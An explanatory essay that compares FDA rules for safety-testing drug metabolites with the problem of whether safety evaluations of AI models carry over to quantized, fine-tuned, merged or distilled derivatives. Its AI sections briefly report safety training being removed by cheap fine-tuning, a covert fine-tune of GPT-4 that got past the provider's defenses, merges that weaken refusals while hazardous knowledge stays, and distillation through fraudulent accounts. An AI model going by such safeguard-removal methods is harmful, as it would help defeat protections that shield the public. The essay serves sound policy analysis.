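# Safety testing of model derivatives, modeled on drug metabolite testing

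## Drug metabolites, model derivatives and the question they share

AI developers usually run safety tests on a model before they release it. They check, for example, whether the model knows enough to help someone build a weapon, and whether it refuses to help. The results apply to the version tested, but many people run derivatives of it. A derivative may be a copy that someone has compressed to fit on a laptop, trained further on legal documents or blended with a second model, or it may be a smaller model trained on the original's answers. If the original passed its safety tests, what can anyone conclude about its derivatives?

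Drug regulators face a similar problem because the body turns a drug into other compounds, called metabolites, and the patient is exposed to those too. Companies test the drug itself (the parent drug) on animals, but they do not routinely test each metabolite. *Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites* (2020), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to identify the metabolites that need their own tests. The FDA presumes that tests of the parent usually cover the metabolites as well. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue roughly the opposite for AI. They argue that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, its safety evaluation does not transfer to the versions other people make from it.

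### How the body changes a drug

Most drug metabolism happens in the liver and usually produces a compound that the body can excrete more easily. Le explains in *Drug Metabolism* that many drugs go through two kinds of reaction.

In a phase 1 reaction, an enzyme alters the drug molecule through oxidation, reduction or hydrolysis (splitting with water). This adds or exposes a small chemical group, such as an oxygen atom joined to a hydrogen atom, or cuts a piece off. The cytochrome P450 family of enzymes carries out most of these reactions. The product is often still active, according to the medical reference StatPearls (2025).

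In a phase 2 reaction, an enzyme attaches a substance the body already has, such as glucuronic acid, sulfate or the amino acid glycine, to the molecule. The product is larger, dissolves in water and usually no longer acts as a drug. The kidneys and liver then remove it. The phase numbers refer to types of reaction, not a fixed order, so a drug that already has a suitable chemical group can skip phase 1.

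Metabolism mostly inactivates drugs, but Le notes that some metabolites are more active than the parent drug. Drug designers exploit this with prodrugs, which do little until the body converts them. The same chemistry can turn a harmless compound into a toxic one. According to StatPearls, the damage depends on how quickly the body converts the toxic compound into something safer, how much of it builds up in cells and what kind of injury it causes. The FDA therefore considers phase 1 metabolites more likely to need a safety check. It mostly exempts phase 2 metabolites, apart from a few suspect types such as acyl glucuronides.

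Genes, liver disease and other medicines affect how fast a patient metabolizes a drug, and the liver's cytochrome P450 capacity falls by 30 per cent or more with age. Two patients on the same dose can therefore have quite different mixtures of the drug and its metabolites in their blood.

Testing the parent drug is normally enough because the test animals metabolize it too. When researchers give a rat the parent drug, its liver enzymes make metabolites, often the same ones that human enzymes make. Any harm from those metabolites shows up in the study along with any harm from the parent, and researchers don't need to know which compound caused it. The animals do need enough exposure to the metabolite, which toxicologists usually measure as its concentration in the blood summed over time (the area under the curve, or AUC). If at least one test species had about as much exposure to the metabolite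 as patients will have, or more, the FDA considers the metabolite's contribution to the drug's toxicity established. Toxicity studies use high doses, so an animal that converts only a small share of the drug can still reach the human level of exposure. We can call this condition "coverage".

Coverage fails when humans make a metabolite that the test animals do not make, or make much less of. The FDA calls such a metabolite disproportionate. Metabolites that appear only in humans are rare. More often, humans make more of a metabolite than the animals do. The FDA is generally concerned about a disproportionate metabolite only when it exceeds ten per cent of all drug-related exposure.

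A test animal makes a drug's metabolites as a side effect of the test. This has no obvious counterpart in AI, because testing a model does not produce its compressed or retrained versions. Coverage for a model therefore has to mean, more loosely, that the tests of the original already examined the properties that matter in the derivative. Whether they did depends a good deal on how the derivative was made.

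### Four ways to make a derivative

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers only send requests and receive answers.

Quantization is the simplest of the four changes. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and quantization stores it in fewer, often 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels (in practice with a separate scale for each small block of parameters). At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, so it can run on much cheaper hardware. People who quantize a model normally want its behavior to stay the same.

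Developers quantize their own models, but other people do much of this work too. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. They describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's large models rather than train their own. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, the most recent in the data. Someone who downloads a well-known model may well be getting a copy quantized by a volunteer group.

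Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Here the maker does want the model's behavior to change. A hospital might want better answers about radiology, and a hobbyist might want a more colorful writing style. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, the training can adjust all the parameters or, with a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only a subset. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write that those who modify other developers' models include individuals, academics, start-ups, multinational corporations and some people who mean to do harm. Drawing on earlier research, they estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

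Merging combines the parameters of two or more models by arithmetic, with no training at all. In the simplest version, a person picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and computes every parameter of the new model as

θ(merged) = λ · θ(A) + (1 − λ) · θ(B)

where θ(A) and θ(B) are the matching parameters of the two parents. If a parameter is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, an even blend gives 0.4. The parents need the same internal layout for this to make sense, so people usually merge models that descend from a common ancestor. It is a hobbyist's method as much as a company's, since it runs on consumer hardware and can require little more than choosing λ. *Model Merging* (2026) puts the share of merged models on one Hugging Face leaderboard at roughly 30 per cent. Users seem to download them much less than that suggests: in the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined,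 merges made up 1.3 per cent of downloads in 2025.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and has its own parameters, so it need not inherit any of the teacher's. It learns the teacher's behavior to the extent that the teacher's outputs reveal it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers.

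Outsiders need a model's weights to quantize or merge it, which in practice limits them to open-weight models. Fine-tuning and distillation are also possible with closed models. Google Cloud lets customers fine-tune several closed Gemini models, producing a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original ones. OpenAI is winding down a similar service. Existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform from January 6, 2027, but the models they have already made will run until OpenAI retires the underlying ones.

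A provider that hosts the fine-tuned model keeps some control over it. Toh and Jain argue that the provider can detect an attempt to remove the safeguards and withdraw the model, whereas nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. But detection can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, and got past the defenses.

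Distillation needs even less cooperation, because anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can train on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its closed model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The original developer may never learn that such a derivative exists.

People also modify models that have already been modified. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees of models on Hugging Face from the records uploaders provide. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and runs to five generations. Of the eighteen models made directly from IBM's release, thirteen were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants. A model in the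 tree's last generation is several modifications away from anything IBM tested.

Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that describe a model and its limitations, tend to get shorter from parent to derivative. Distilled models are even harder to trace because their makers rarely disclose in any standard form which models supplied the training material. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a hidden heritage problem, in which a user cannot tell whether a model's way of refusing requests came from an earlier system, or which one. A chemist, by contrast, can look for a parent drug's metabolites in a blood sample.

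### Capability, compliance and reliability

Safety covers several properties of a model, and a modification can change one without changing the others. According to Williams and colleagues, a modification can raise risk by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse or avoid harmful requests. Either can happen by accident. For people who use a model for ordinary work, a third property, the accuracy of its answers, matters at least as much.

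Capability is what the model can do at its best. Testers measure it by trying to get the model's strongest performance on hard tasks, for example in virology or hacking. Compliance is how often the model goes along with harmful requests. Testers measure it by sending such requests and counting how many the model answers. Reliability is how consistently the model gets routine tasks right, which testers measure with error rates, ideally over many repetitions.

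A model's refusals, knowledge and accuracy can vary separately. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still have all the relevant chemistry in its parameters, and anyone who removes the refusals can get it. A small model may answer any question but contain too little information to help a poisoner. A quantized model might refuse exactly what the original refused and still get more drug doses wrong.

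*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the first of these splits. It reports an experiment on two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers merged the instruction-trained version of each model with its base model, the version from before that training, in proportions from one-tenth to nine-tenths. As the base model's share grew, the safeguards weakened: scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, worsened and settled near the base model's level. The dangerous knowledge remained, with scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly moving; Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent throughout. ToxiGen measures compliance only indirectly, since producing toxic language is not the same as helping with a weapon, but a developer who had looked only at the knowledge scores would have seen almost no change.

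The distinction also limits what follows from Toh and Jain's argument. Their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed models' safety training by fine-tuning, in some cases for under $200. These experiments give good reason not to use the original model's refusal rate to predict what a fine-tuned version will do, but much weaker reason to discard the original's capability results. They are also not direct evidence about quantization or merging, which Toh and Jain group with fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* makes a related claim about distillation, that models trained on Claude's outputs will not have its safety measures. The company gives this as a reason for restricting the practice, along with the more commercial reason that such models compete with its own.

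Capability can also change. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A derivative can therefore become more dangerous while its safeguards stay the same. Deliberate misuse requires a model that is able to help and complies with the request, while poor reliability is enough to cause an accident.

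Toxicologists make a similar distinction. A metabolite may have no effect on the drug's target receptor, but the FDA does not accept this as proof that the metabolite is harmless, because it can still do damage elsewhere in the body.

In the closest published comparison between modified models and medicines, Williams and colleagues liken modified models to generic drugs, whose makers must show that their product is equivalent to the brand-name original. Nobody seems to have set out the comparison with metabolites in full, so its implications for AI are inferences and carry no regulatory authority. The metabolite comparison does start from a more realistic expectation, since a metabolite is a different compound from its parent and the FDA does not require the two to match. The FDA asks whether the animals in the existing tests already had enough of the metabolite in their blood.

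## Drugs whose metabolites caused the harm

Toxicologists usually check an animal's exposure to a metabolite with a blood sample, but this does not work for the metabolite that makes an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) dangerous. It reacts with nearby molecules so soon after the liver makes it that little or none reaches the blood.

### Acetaminophen

The liver disposes of most acetaminophen by attaching glucuronic acid or sulfate to it, but cytochrome P450 enzymes oxidize a small share to N-acetyl-p-benzoquinone imine (NAPQI), which bonds readily to proteins. According to *Metabolites in the regulatory risk assessment of pesticides in the EU*, the liver cell attaches NAPQI to glutathione, a small molecule that neutralizes reactive compounds, and the product leaves in the urine, but after an overdose the cell makes more NAPQI than its glutathione can neutralize. Once the glutathione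 runs out, NAPQI bonds to the cell's proteins and the cell dies.

Researchers can estimate how much NAPQI a person makes by measuring its glutathione products in urine. The estimate is about 8 per cent of a paracetamol dose, but the true figure is probably somewhat higher because the method underestimates it. At 8 per cent, a 0.5-gram dose produces 40 milligrams of NAPQI and a 3-gram dose produces 240 milligrams. The usual advice is to take less than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and toxicologists consider even 10 grams a modest overdose. Toxic doses saturate the glucuronic acid and sulfate routes, and the body may then make more than a gram of NAPQI in a day.

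Animal tests can detect this danger. Guengerich's *Mechanisms of Drug Toxicity and Relevance to Pharmaceutical Development* uses acetaminophen as the example of liver toxicity that depends on dose, shows up before human trials and has useful animal models. The animals therefore provide coverage, as the previous section uses the term. Acetaminophen harms patients mainly when they take too much, and in February 2008 an FDA working group recommended ways to reduce accidental and deliberate overdoses (FDA, 2008).

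The last step, from bonding to cell death, is less certain. Researchers have known since 1973 that acetaminophen bonds to proteins, but according to Guengerich, the evidence that such bonding causes drug toxicity is still largely correlative. Where the bonding happens may matter more than the total amount. Acetaminophen and a close chemical relative, 3-hydroxyacetanilide, bond to similar total amounts of protein, but acetaminophen's reactive product bonds more in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, while the relative's product bonds more in the surrounding fluid.

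### Felbamate

Some patients who took felbamate, an epilepsy drug, developed liver damage or aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells. The drug carries a boxed warning about the liver, the strongest the FDA can require. The leading suspected cause is a metabolite called 2-phenylpropenal. Like NAPQI, it bonds to proteins, and the body neutralizes it with glutathione. The resulting products in urine account for 6.3 per cent of the dose, or about 150 milligrams for a patient taking 2.4 grams a day.

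Acetaminophen damages almost anyone's liver at a high enough dose, whereas felbamate harms only a few of the people who take it at normal doses. Toxicologists call reactions like those to felbamate idiosyncratic. Guengerich estimates that they occur in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 people, and doubts that any animal model predicts them well. Clinical trials easily miss them too. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a case.

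The urine figure shows how much 2-phenylpropenal people make, but not whether rats make less. It therefore can't establish that 2-phenylpropenal is a disproportionate metabolite, meaning one that humans make more of than the test animals do, or that the animal tests failed because rats were exposed to too little of it.

Even equal exposure might not have revealed the danger, because only a few people are susceptible. One theory is that the reactive metabolite binds to a protein and some patients' immune systems then attack the altered protein. Another is that two uncommon traits occur in the same person. If one person in 100 makes a reactive metabolite unusually fast, and one in 100 lacks the enzyme that neutralizes it, about one in 10,000 will have both traits. Guengerich knows of no solid example of the second mechanism.

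### Risperidone

Risperidone, an antipsychotic, blocks receptors for the brain chemicals dopamine and serotonin. The liver converts it to 9-hydroxyrisperidone by adding one oxygen atom. This metabolite is stable and blocks the same receptors just as strongly.

For a given set of compounds that compete for a receptor, the share of receptors they occupy is

occupancy = s / (1 + s)

where s is the sum, over all the compounds, of each one's unbound concentration divided by the concentration at which it would occupy half the receptors on its own. (Only the unbound part counts, because drug molecules attached to blood proteins cannot reach the receptor.) Suppose a parent drug has s = 3 and therefore occupies 75 per cent of the receptors. A metabolite with a quarter of the parent's potency, at the same unbound concentration, raises s to 3.75 and occupancy to only 79 per cent. Most weak metabolites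 add little in this way.

Risperidone's metabolite is as potent as the parent drug and stays in the body longer, and 23 per cent of it is unbound in blood, compared with 10 per cent of the parent. After a 2.5-milligram dose, risperidone alone would occupy about 15 per cent of the relevant dopamine receptors and 40 per cent of the serotonin receptors. Together with its metabolite, it would occupy 50 and 95 per cent. Antipsychotics can cause movement disorders when they block too many dopamine receptors, so a doctor who considered only the parent's concentration would underestimate the risk.

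The standard human study of drug metabolism can miss part of this effect. Researchers give volunteers a radioactively labeled dose and follow the label through blood, urine and feces. They normally give only one dose, so they do not directly see a long-lasting metabolite build up over weeks of treatment. If the radioactivity stays in the blood much longer than the parent drug, however, a metabolite may be likely to build up.

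An active metabolite isn't necessarily a problem if doctors know about it and set the dose accordingly. For example, much of the effect of losartan, a blood pressure drug, comes from a metabolite.

### Terfenadine

With terfenadine, an allergy drug, the parent was the dangerous compound. It blocks the histamine receptor that causes allergic symptoms but also blocks the hERG channel, which lets potassium out of heart muscle cells so they can recover between beats. Blocking this channel can disturb the heart's rhythm, in rare cases fatally.

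The liver normally converts terfenadine to the metabolite fexofenadine. When another medicine blocked that conversion, terfenadine built up in the blood and disturbed the heart. Fexofenadine still blocks the histamine receptor but hardly affects the heart's hERG channel. Its molecule carries both a positive and a negative charge, and such molecules rarely fit the channel. Fexofenadine later replaced terfenadine as the safer drug.

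Metabolism does not usually remove a side effect so completely. Halofantrine, a malaria drug, blocks half of the heart's hERG channels at a concentration of 22 nanomolar. Its main metabolite does so at 72 nanomolar, which makes it about a third as potent at blocking them. Changes that weaken a drug's side effects usually weaken its intended effect too.

### Four types of toxicity

Toxicologists can group these harms into four types, according to how the drug or metabolite causes them.

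| Type | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The compound acts on a particular receptor, enzyme or channel, either the intended target (A1) or another one (A2) | Risperidone and its metabolite (A1); terfenadine itself (A2) |
| B | A few patients react at normal doses, probably after a reactive metabolite bonds to their proteins | Felbamate |
| C | A reactive compound damages tissue directly and quickly | Acetaminophen overdose |
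| D | The chemistry resembles types B and C, but the harm appears later, sometimes after years | Some cancers and birth defects |

In type A reactions, the parent drug is the most common cause of harm. Active metabolites usually differ from the parent by a small change, such as an added oxygen atom, and tend to have the same effects with equal or lower potency. They very rarely have a strong effect on a receptor that the parent did not act on. Scientists can usually find these metabolites in blood and can test them on receptors in the laboratory.

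Reactive metabolites cause much of the harm in types B, C and D, and are harder to find. Empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, produced clear signs of metabolite toxicity in rats, yet researchers found no direct product of the reactive metabolite in the blood. Researchers often have to look in urine for the stable products that reactive metabolites leave behind, as with NAPQI. In its 2008 guidance on metabolites, the FDA wrote that measuring these stable products might make further evaluation unnecessary. By 2020 it had dropped that conclusion and wrote only that they can be measured in some cases.

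A metabolite can also cause harm by interfering with a different drug. Gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats, has a metabolite that slows the body's removal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug. Some patients who took the two together died from muscle breakdown. The metabolite is a glucuronide, a product of the phase 2 reactions that usually make a drug harmless.

### Suspicion and proof

Scientists often suspect a metabolite when a drug harms an animal or a patient and its intended action doesn't explain the harm, but they are usually wrong, or at least unable to prove that the metabolite caused it.

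Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, can cause birth defects. The drug itself could explain them without any contribution from a metabolite, although for years many researchers attributed them to reactive metabolites. Their view was plausible because phenytoin forms a reactive compound called an arene oxide, as *Green electrosynthesis of drug metabolites* notes. Phenytoin also blocks the hERG channel, though only at about twice the concentration it needs to block its intended target, the sodium channel. Drugs that block hERG can slow or stop a fetus's heart at concentrations that do not affect the mother. The fetus then loses oxygen, and the loss and return of blood flow can produce cleft lips and palates, shortened fingers and heart defects.

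Guengerich reports a review by Walgren and colleagues of 14 drugs that left the US market because of liver damage. Nine of them (64 per cent) form reactive products, as do 10 of 14 drugs that have boxed warnings about the liver. The review did not count how many safe drugs also form reactive products, so these figures can't show whether such products are more common in harmful drugs. Later studies compared safe drugs with drugs that damage the liver. The harmful drugs bonded to more protein on average, but the two groups overlapped considerably. A test based on protein bonding alone would therefore reject some safe drugs and pass some dangerous ones.

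Troglitazone, one of the 14, could have damaged the liver in several ways. It forms reactive products, and both the parent drug and a sulfate metabolite interfere with the transport of bile acids out of the liver. The drug came off the market in 2000 without the FDA having to determine which of these caused the damage.

Guengerich cites figures from the drug companies DuPont-Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb on 88 drug candidates with toxicity problems between 1993 and 2006. Metabolism contributed to about 27 per cent of the cases, almost the same share as effects on the intended target. The figure depends on the companies' own diagnoses, and development teams often suspect metabolites on weak evidence, but it probably still reflects a real problem.

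### The concerns behind the rule

In its 2008 guidance, the FDA does not attribute its rule on metabolites to a disaster with one of these drugs, and it names no drug that failed because of an untested metabolite. The guidance does not mention acetaminophen, although the FDA published it in the same month that its working group reported on that drug.

The FDA instead says that it often remained unknown how much metabolites contributed to a drug's toxicity, perhaps partly because older laboratory methods were too insensitive to detect and identify them. During the 1990s, better mass spectrometers, instruments that identify molecules by their mass, made metabolites much easier to find in blood. Companies and regulators then had to decide what to do about compounds they could previously overlook.

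Luffer-Atlas, Obach and Smith (2023), in *A MIST conception*, trace the rule to a joint initiative by the drug industry and major regulators, in which the scientist Tom Baillie played a leading part. (MIST stands for "metabolites in safety testing".) Industry and regulators had met at a workshop in November 2000. Jack Roger of Solvay Pharmaceuticals recalled on a pharmacology mailing list in 2005 that an FDA official told the workshop the agency had no simple definition of a "major" metabolite. This is only one participant's recollection, but it suggests that they were already discussing where to set the threshold.

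Baillie and colleagues from several drug companies published a proposal in 2002. Hastings and colleagues responded with a letter in the same journal in 2003, and Baillie's group replied. In its guidance, the FDA cites the 2002 paper and the 2003 letter to support its advice to look for differences between human and animal metabolism as early as possible. It does not cite them as evidence of particular drug failures.

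The FDA's advice addresses metabolites that test animals make too little of, which is not why acetaminophen and terfenadine were dangerous. Animal tests can reveal the toxicity of NAPQI, acetaminophen's metabolite, and terfenadine's metabolite was safer than the drug. The evidence against the metabolites of felbamate and risperidone concerns their effects in people and how much of them people make, not a shortfall in test animals. The FDA illustrates that shortfall with three drugs it does not name.

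## How the FDA decides which metabolites need their own tests

The FDA sets out its rule on metabolites as a decision tree in the current version of its guidance, from March 2020. The tree starts from a disproportionate metabolite, and the company then takes up to three steps:

1. Work out the metabolite's share of total drug-related exposure in people, which is the exposure to the parent drug and all its metabolites added together. If the share is below 10 per cent, the metabolite needs no further testing.
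2. If the share is above 10 per cent, check whether any of the test species makes the metabolite. If none does, test the metabolite itself.
3. If at least one species makes it, compare the animals' exposure with people's. If the animals' exposure approaches the human level, the metabolite needs no further testing. If it falls short, test the metabolite itself.

Exposure here normally means the AUC at steady state, the stage of repeated dosing when the body removes the drug as fast as the patient takes it. For some drugs, the peak concentration is a better measure. If researchers cannot measure the metabolite in an animal's blood, they can look for it in urine, feces or bile.

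A metabolite may need its own tests even if its levels in the blood are low. One that accounts for more than 10 per cent of the drug leaving the body in urine might harm the kidneys, and one that leaves mainly in bile might harm the bile ducts. The FDA decides case by case whether a company should study these metabolites further.

Companies collect the evidence in stages. Before the first trial in people, they usually mix the drug with liver cells, or with parts of liver cells that contain the enzymes, from humans and several animal species, and compare the products. They then look for the same metabolites in the animals' blood and finally in people's. The FDA strongly recommends doing the human study as early as feasible, because companies have tended to leave it until late in development. The liver experiments are not a good substitute. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi (2017), in *A decade of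 drug metabolite safety testing*, warn that they can be poor predictors of which metabolites will be prominent in human blood. (Luffer-Atlas worked for the drug company Eli Lilly and Atrakchi for the FDA.)

### The ten per cent threshold

Regulators have changed both the percentage threshold for testing a metabolite and the quantity it is measured against. In 2002, Baillie and colleagues proposed that companies look more closely at any metabolite that makes up at least 25 per cent of all drug-related material in human blood. They chose that figure partly because laboratories could reliably measure radioactively labeled metabolites at that level.

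In June 2005 the FDA announced its own draft guidance in *Draft Guidance for Industry on Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites; Availability* (2005). The draft threshold was 10 per cent of drug-related material in human plasma, according to FDAnews' *FDA Releases Guidance on Safety Testing for Drug Metabolites*. In the final guidance of 2008, the FDA instead set the threshold at 10 per cent of exposure to the parent drug alone.

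A year later, European, Japanese and US regulators agreed on a different wording through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug testing. *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (European Medicines Agency, 2009) recommends studying a metabolite in animals only if it exceeds 10 per cent of total drug-related exposure and people have significantly more of it than the animals had. The FDA changed its threshold to match in November 2016 (Brennan, *FDA Revises Guidance on Safety Testing of Drug Metabolites*, 2016) and kept the new threshold in 2020.

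One of the FDA's three worked examples, Case 2, makes it possible to see how much these changes matter. At the maximum recommended dose, people have an AUC of 1,800 for the parent drug and 10,220 for the parent and all its metabolites together. (The FDA gives no units.) The cut-off for this drug would have moved as follows:

| Document | Threshold | Cut-off for the Case 2 drug (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
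| Industry proposal, 2002 | 25% of total | 2,555 |
| FDA draft, 2005 | 10% of total | 1,022 |
| FDA guidance, 2008 | 10% of parent | 180 |
| ICH M3(R2), 2009; FDA revisions, 2016 and 2020 | 10% of total | 1,022 |

Suppose the drug had a metabolite with an AUC of 300. The metabolite would have exceeded the 2008 threshold because its AUC is 17 per cent of the parent's exposure. It would fall below the threshold used since 2016 because its AUC is only 3 per cent of the total.

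The total includes the parent, so a metabolite's share of the total is never larger than its ratio to the parent. The 2016 change could therefore only reduce the number of metabolites above the threshold. The change makes little difference for a drug that stays mostly unchanged in the blood. If the parent accounts for 90 per cent of the total, the 2008 threshold equals 9 per cent of the total. In Case 2, the parent accounts for only 18 per cent, so the 2008 threshold equals 1.8 per cent.

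The FDA says it chose 10 per cent to be consistent with other guidance. It cites documents on drug residues in farm animals and on the Environmental Protection Agency's tests of chemicals. It gives no toxicological argument for the number, and critics object that a percentage doesn't account for the size of the dose. The ICH guideline partly addresses this objection by allowing that a higher percentage may be more appropriate if patients take less than 10 milligrams of a drug a day.

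To calculate a metabolite's share of total drug-related exposure, a company first has to estimate the total, normally from a single-dose study of the radioactively labelled drug. Regulators explain in the FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2013), a set of questions and answers on the ICH guideline, that they accept this estimate even though a single dose does not show exposure at steady state. If later repeated-dose trials show that a metabolite has built up past 10 per cent of the total, the company should consider further animal studies.

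Companies can also rule out many metabolites without knowing the total. If a metabolite's exposure is less than a tenth of the parent's or another metabolite's, it is also less than a tenth of the total.

### How much exposure animals need

The FDA's guidance calls for roughly equal exposure in animals and humans, but the FDA and the other ICH regulators give a more lenient figure in their questions and answers. They generally regard a twofold difference in average AUC as meaningful, so they usually accept animal exposure of at least 50 per cent of the human level as coverage.

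The FDA applies a stricter test when a metabolite makes up most of the total human exposure. It is then appropriate for the animals to be exposed to more of the metabolite than people are. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi describe this test slightly differently, saying that animal exposure must equal or exceed human exposure. They add that companies generally compare total concentrations, including the portion bound to blood proteins, and that the FDA decides case by case whether the animal exposure is sufficient.

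The answer also depends on which animal dose the company uses for the comparison. Normally it uses the highest dose the animals can tolerate, since the parent and its metabolites both contribute to any organ damage that appears at that dose. But if the damage would be too dangerous in patients, or doctors could not monitor it, the company has to use the highest dose that did not cause it, which makes coverage harder to show.

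Only one species needs enough exposure to the metabolite, but it has to be a species used in the relevant study. Regulators want coverage in one species in the general toxicity studies, one in the studies of embryos and fetuses, and one in the cancer studies. If the drug doesn't need cancer studies, they want coverage in a test for chromosome damage in live animals instead. Dogs can therefore provide coverage for general toxicity but usually not for cancer, because companies usually run cancer studies in rats and mice.

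In the FDA's Case 1, a metabolite seemed disproportionately high in humans, but the animal studies turned out to cover it. The metabolite accounted for 20 per cent of the radioactivity in human plasma, 5 per cent in dogs and 1 to 2 per cent in rats. On those figures alone, people seemed to have up to 20 times as much exposure as the animals, and the initial recommendation was to test the metabolite.

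However, these percentages are shares of different totals. If a metabolite is 1 per cent of a rat's total exposure and 20 per cent of a person's, the rat is exposed to as much of it as the person when the rat's total is 20 times as high. For a dog at 5 per cent, the total has to be only 4 times as high. Doses that achieve this can be practical, since the ICH guideline generally accepts 50 times patients' exposure to the parent drug as a high enough maximum for animal studies.

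In Case 1, the highest doses in the rat and dog studies gave the animals at least as much of the metabolite as patients would have at the maximum recommended dose. Exposure was also adequate in the live-animal genetic toxicity study and in the embryo-fetal and cancer studies, so the company only had to measure the metabolite in studies of the parent drug and did not have to test it separately.

### A metabolite with more exposure than its parent

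Case 2 is more difficult. The body first converts the drug to the metabolites M1 and M2, then oxidizes these to M3 and M4. Liver preparations from humans, monkeys and dogs made mainly M1 and M4, while those from rats, mice and rabbits made M2 and M3. Blood samples later confirmed the pattern.

| AUC over 24 hours at the maximum dose | Human | Monkey | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total drug-related exposure | 10,220 | 24,240 | 15,135 |
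| Parent drug | 1,800 | 15,000 | 12,500 |
| M4 | 7,700 | 5,000 | 135 |

M4 makes up 75 per cent of human exposure (7,700 of 10,220), far above the threshold under any version of the rule. The drug's other metabolites add up to just 720, so none of them could exceed today's threshold of 1,022. Under the 2008 threshold of 180, M1, M2 and M3 could all have qualified too.

At the second step, monkeys clearly make M4. At the third, their M4 level reached 5,000, or 65 per cent of the human level. Because M4 makes up most of human exposure, the stricter test applies, and the monkeys fall well short of it, though they would have passed the usual 50 per cent test. Their M4 level was too low even though they had much more of the parent drug than patients do.

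Rats reached less than 2 per cent of human exposure to M4, so even a lifelong cancer study of the parent drug in rats would have revealed very little about M4. This would have been a concern even if the monkeys had reached the human level, because companies do not normally run cancer studies in monkeys.

The FDA itself does not apply the 50 per cent test to Case 2, which it first published in 2008, before the regulators finalized their answers on metabolites in 2011. But it says the company had to test M4 directly, which agrees with the stricter test.

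There was already reason to suspect M4. The parent drug caused severe toxicity in monkeys but not in rats, and some of the damage in monkeys was to organs where the researchers had not seen it before. The monkeys had 37 times as much M4 as the rats but only 1.2 times as much of the parent drug. That makes M4 a plausible cause, but the species differ in many other ways, and the FDA does not report whether later studies confirmed that M4 was responsible.

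The company gave M4 to rats for three months and studied its effects on rat embryos and fetuses. In laboratory tests, M4 caused point mutations (small changes in DNA) and chromosome damage, neither of which the parent drug had caused. M4 had no effect on the drug's target receptors. Because of the genetic results, the FDA recommended a cancer study that included M4.

A positive genetic test does not prove that a compound causes cancer in people or animals. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi describe a real drug with a similar history, azilsartan medoxomil, which the FDA approved for high blood pressure in 2011. The body converts it to azilsartan, the active compound, and then to a metabolite called M-II. Patients' exposure to M-II is about half their exposure to azilsartan. M-II damaged chromosomes in hamster lung cells, although other genetic tests were negative. The company then tested whether M-II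 caused cancer in mice over 26 weeks and in rats over two years, and found no cancer caused by it. At the highest doses, exposure to M-II was about 30 times the patient average in mice and about 7 times in rats.

Such studies are rare. The FDA committee that assesses cancer studies typically reviews at most one a year in which a company gave rodents a major human metabolite. More often, Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi write, at least one of the original test species already has enough of the metabolite.

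### Tests of the metabolite itself

If the original test animals do not make enough of the metabolite, the company can first look for another species that does. The FDA suggests choosing one that researchers routinely use in toxicity studies and testing the parent drug in it, so that the animal still makes the metabolite in its own body.

If no suitable species exists, the company has to synthesize the metabolite and give it to animals directly. The FDA acknowledges that this can be difficult and that the results can be misleading. The animals may convert the metabolite into compounds that patients do not make from the drug, and the metabolite given on its own may cause harm that did not appear when animals took the parent drug.

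The FDA recommends up to four kinds of study:

| Study | When it applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | When the metabolite needs direct testing | Gives animals several times the human exposure, or at least a comparable level, preferably by the same route patients use |
| Genetic toxicity | When the metabolite needs direct testing | Runs one laboratory test for point mutations and one for chromosome damage; may need the full set of tests if either result is positive or unclear |
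| Embryo-fetal development | When women who could become pregnant may take the drug | Doses pregnant animals, sometimes of only one species |
| Cancer | When patients take the drug continuously for at least six months, or repeatedly for a chronic or recurring condition, and studies of the parent do not settle the question | Runs a single cancer study or an accepted alternative |

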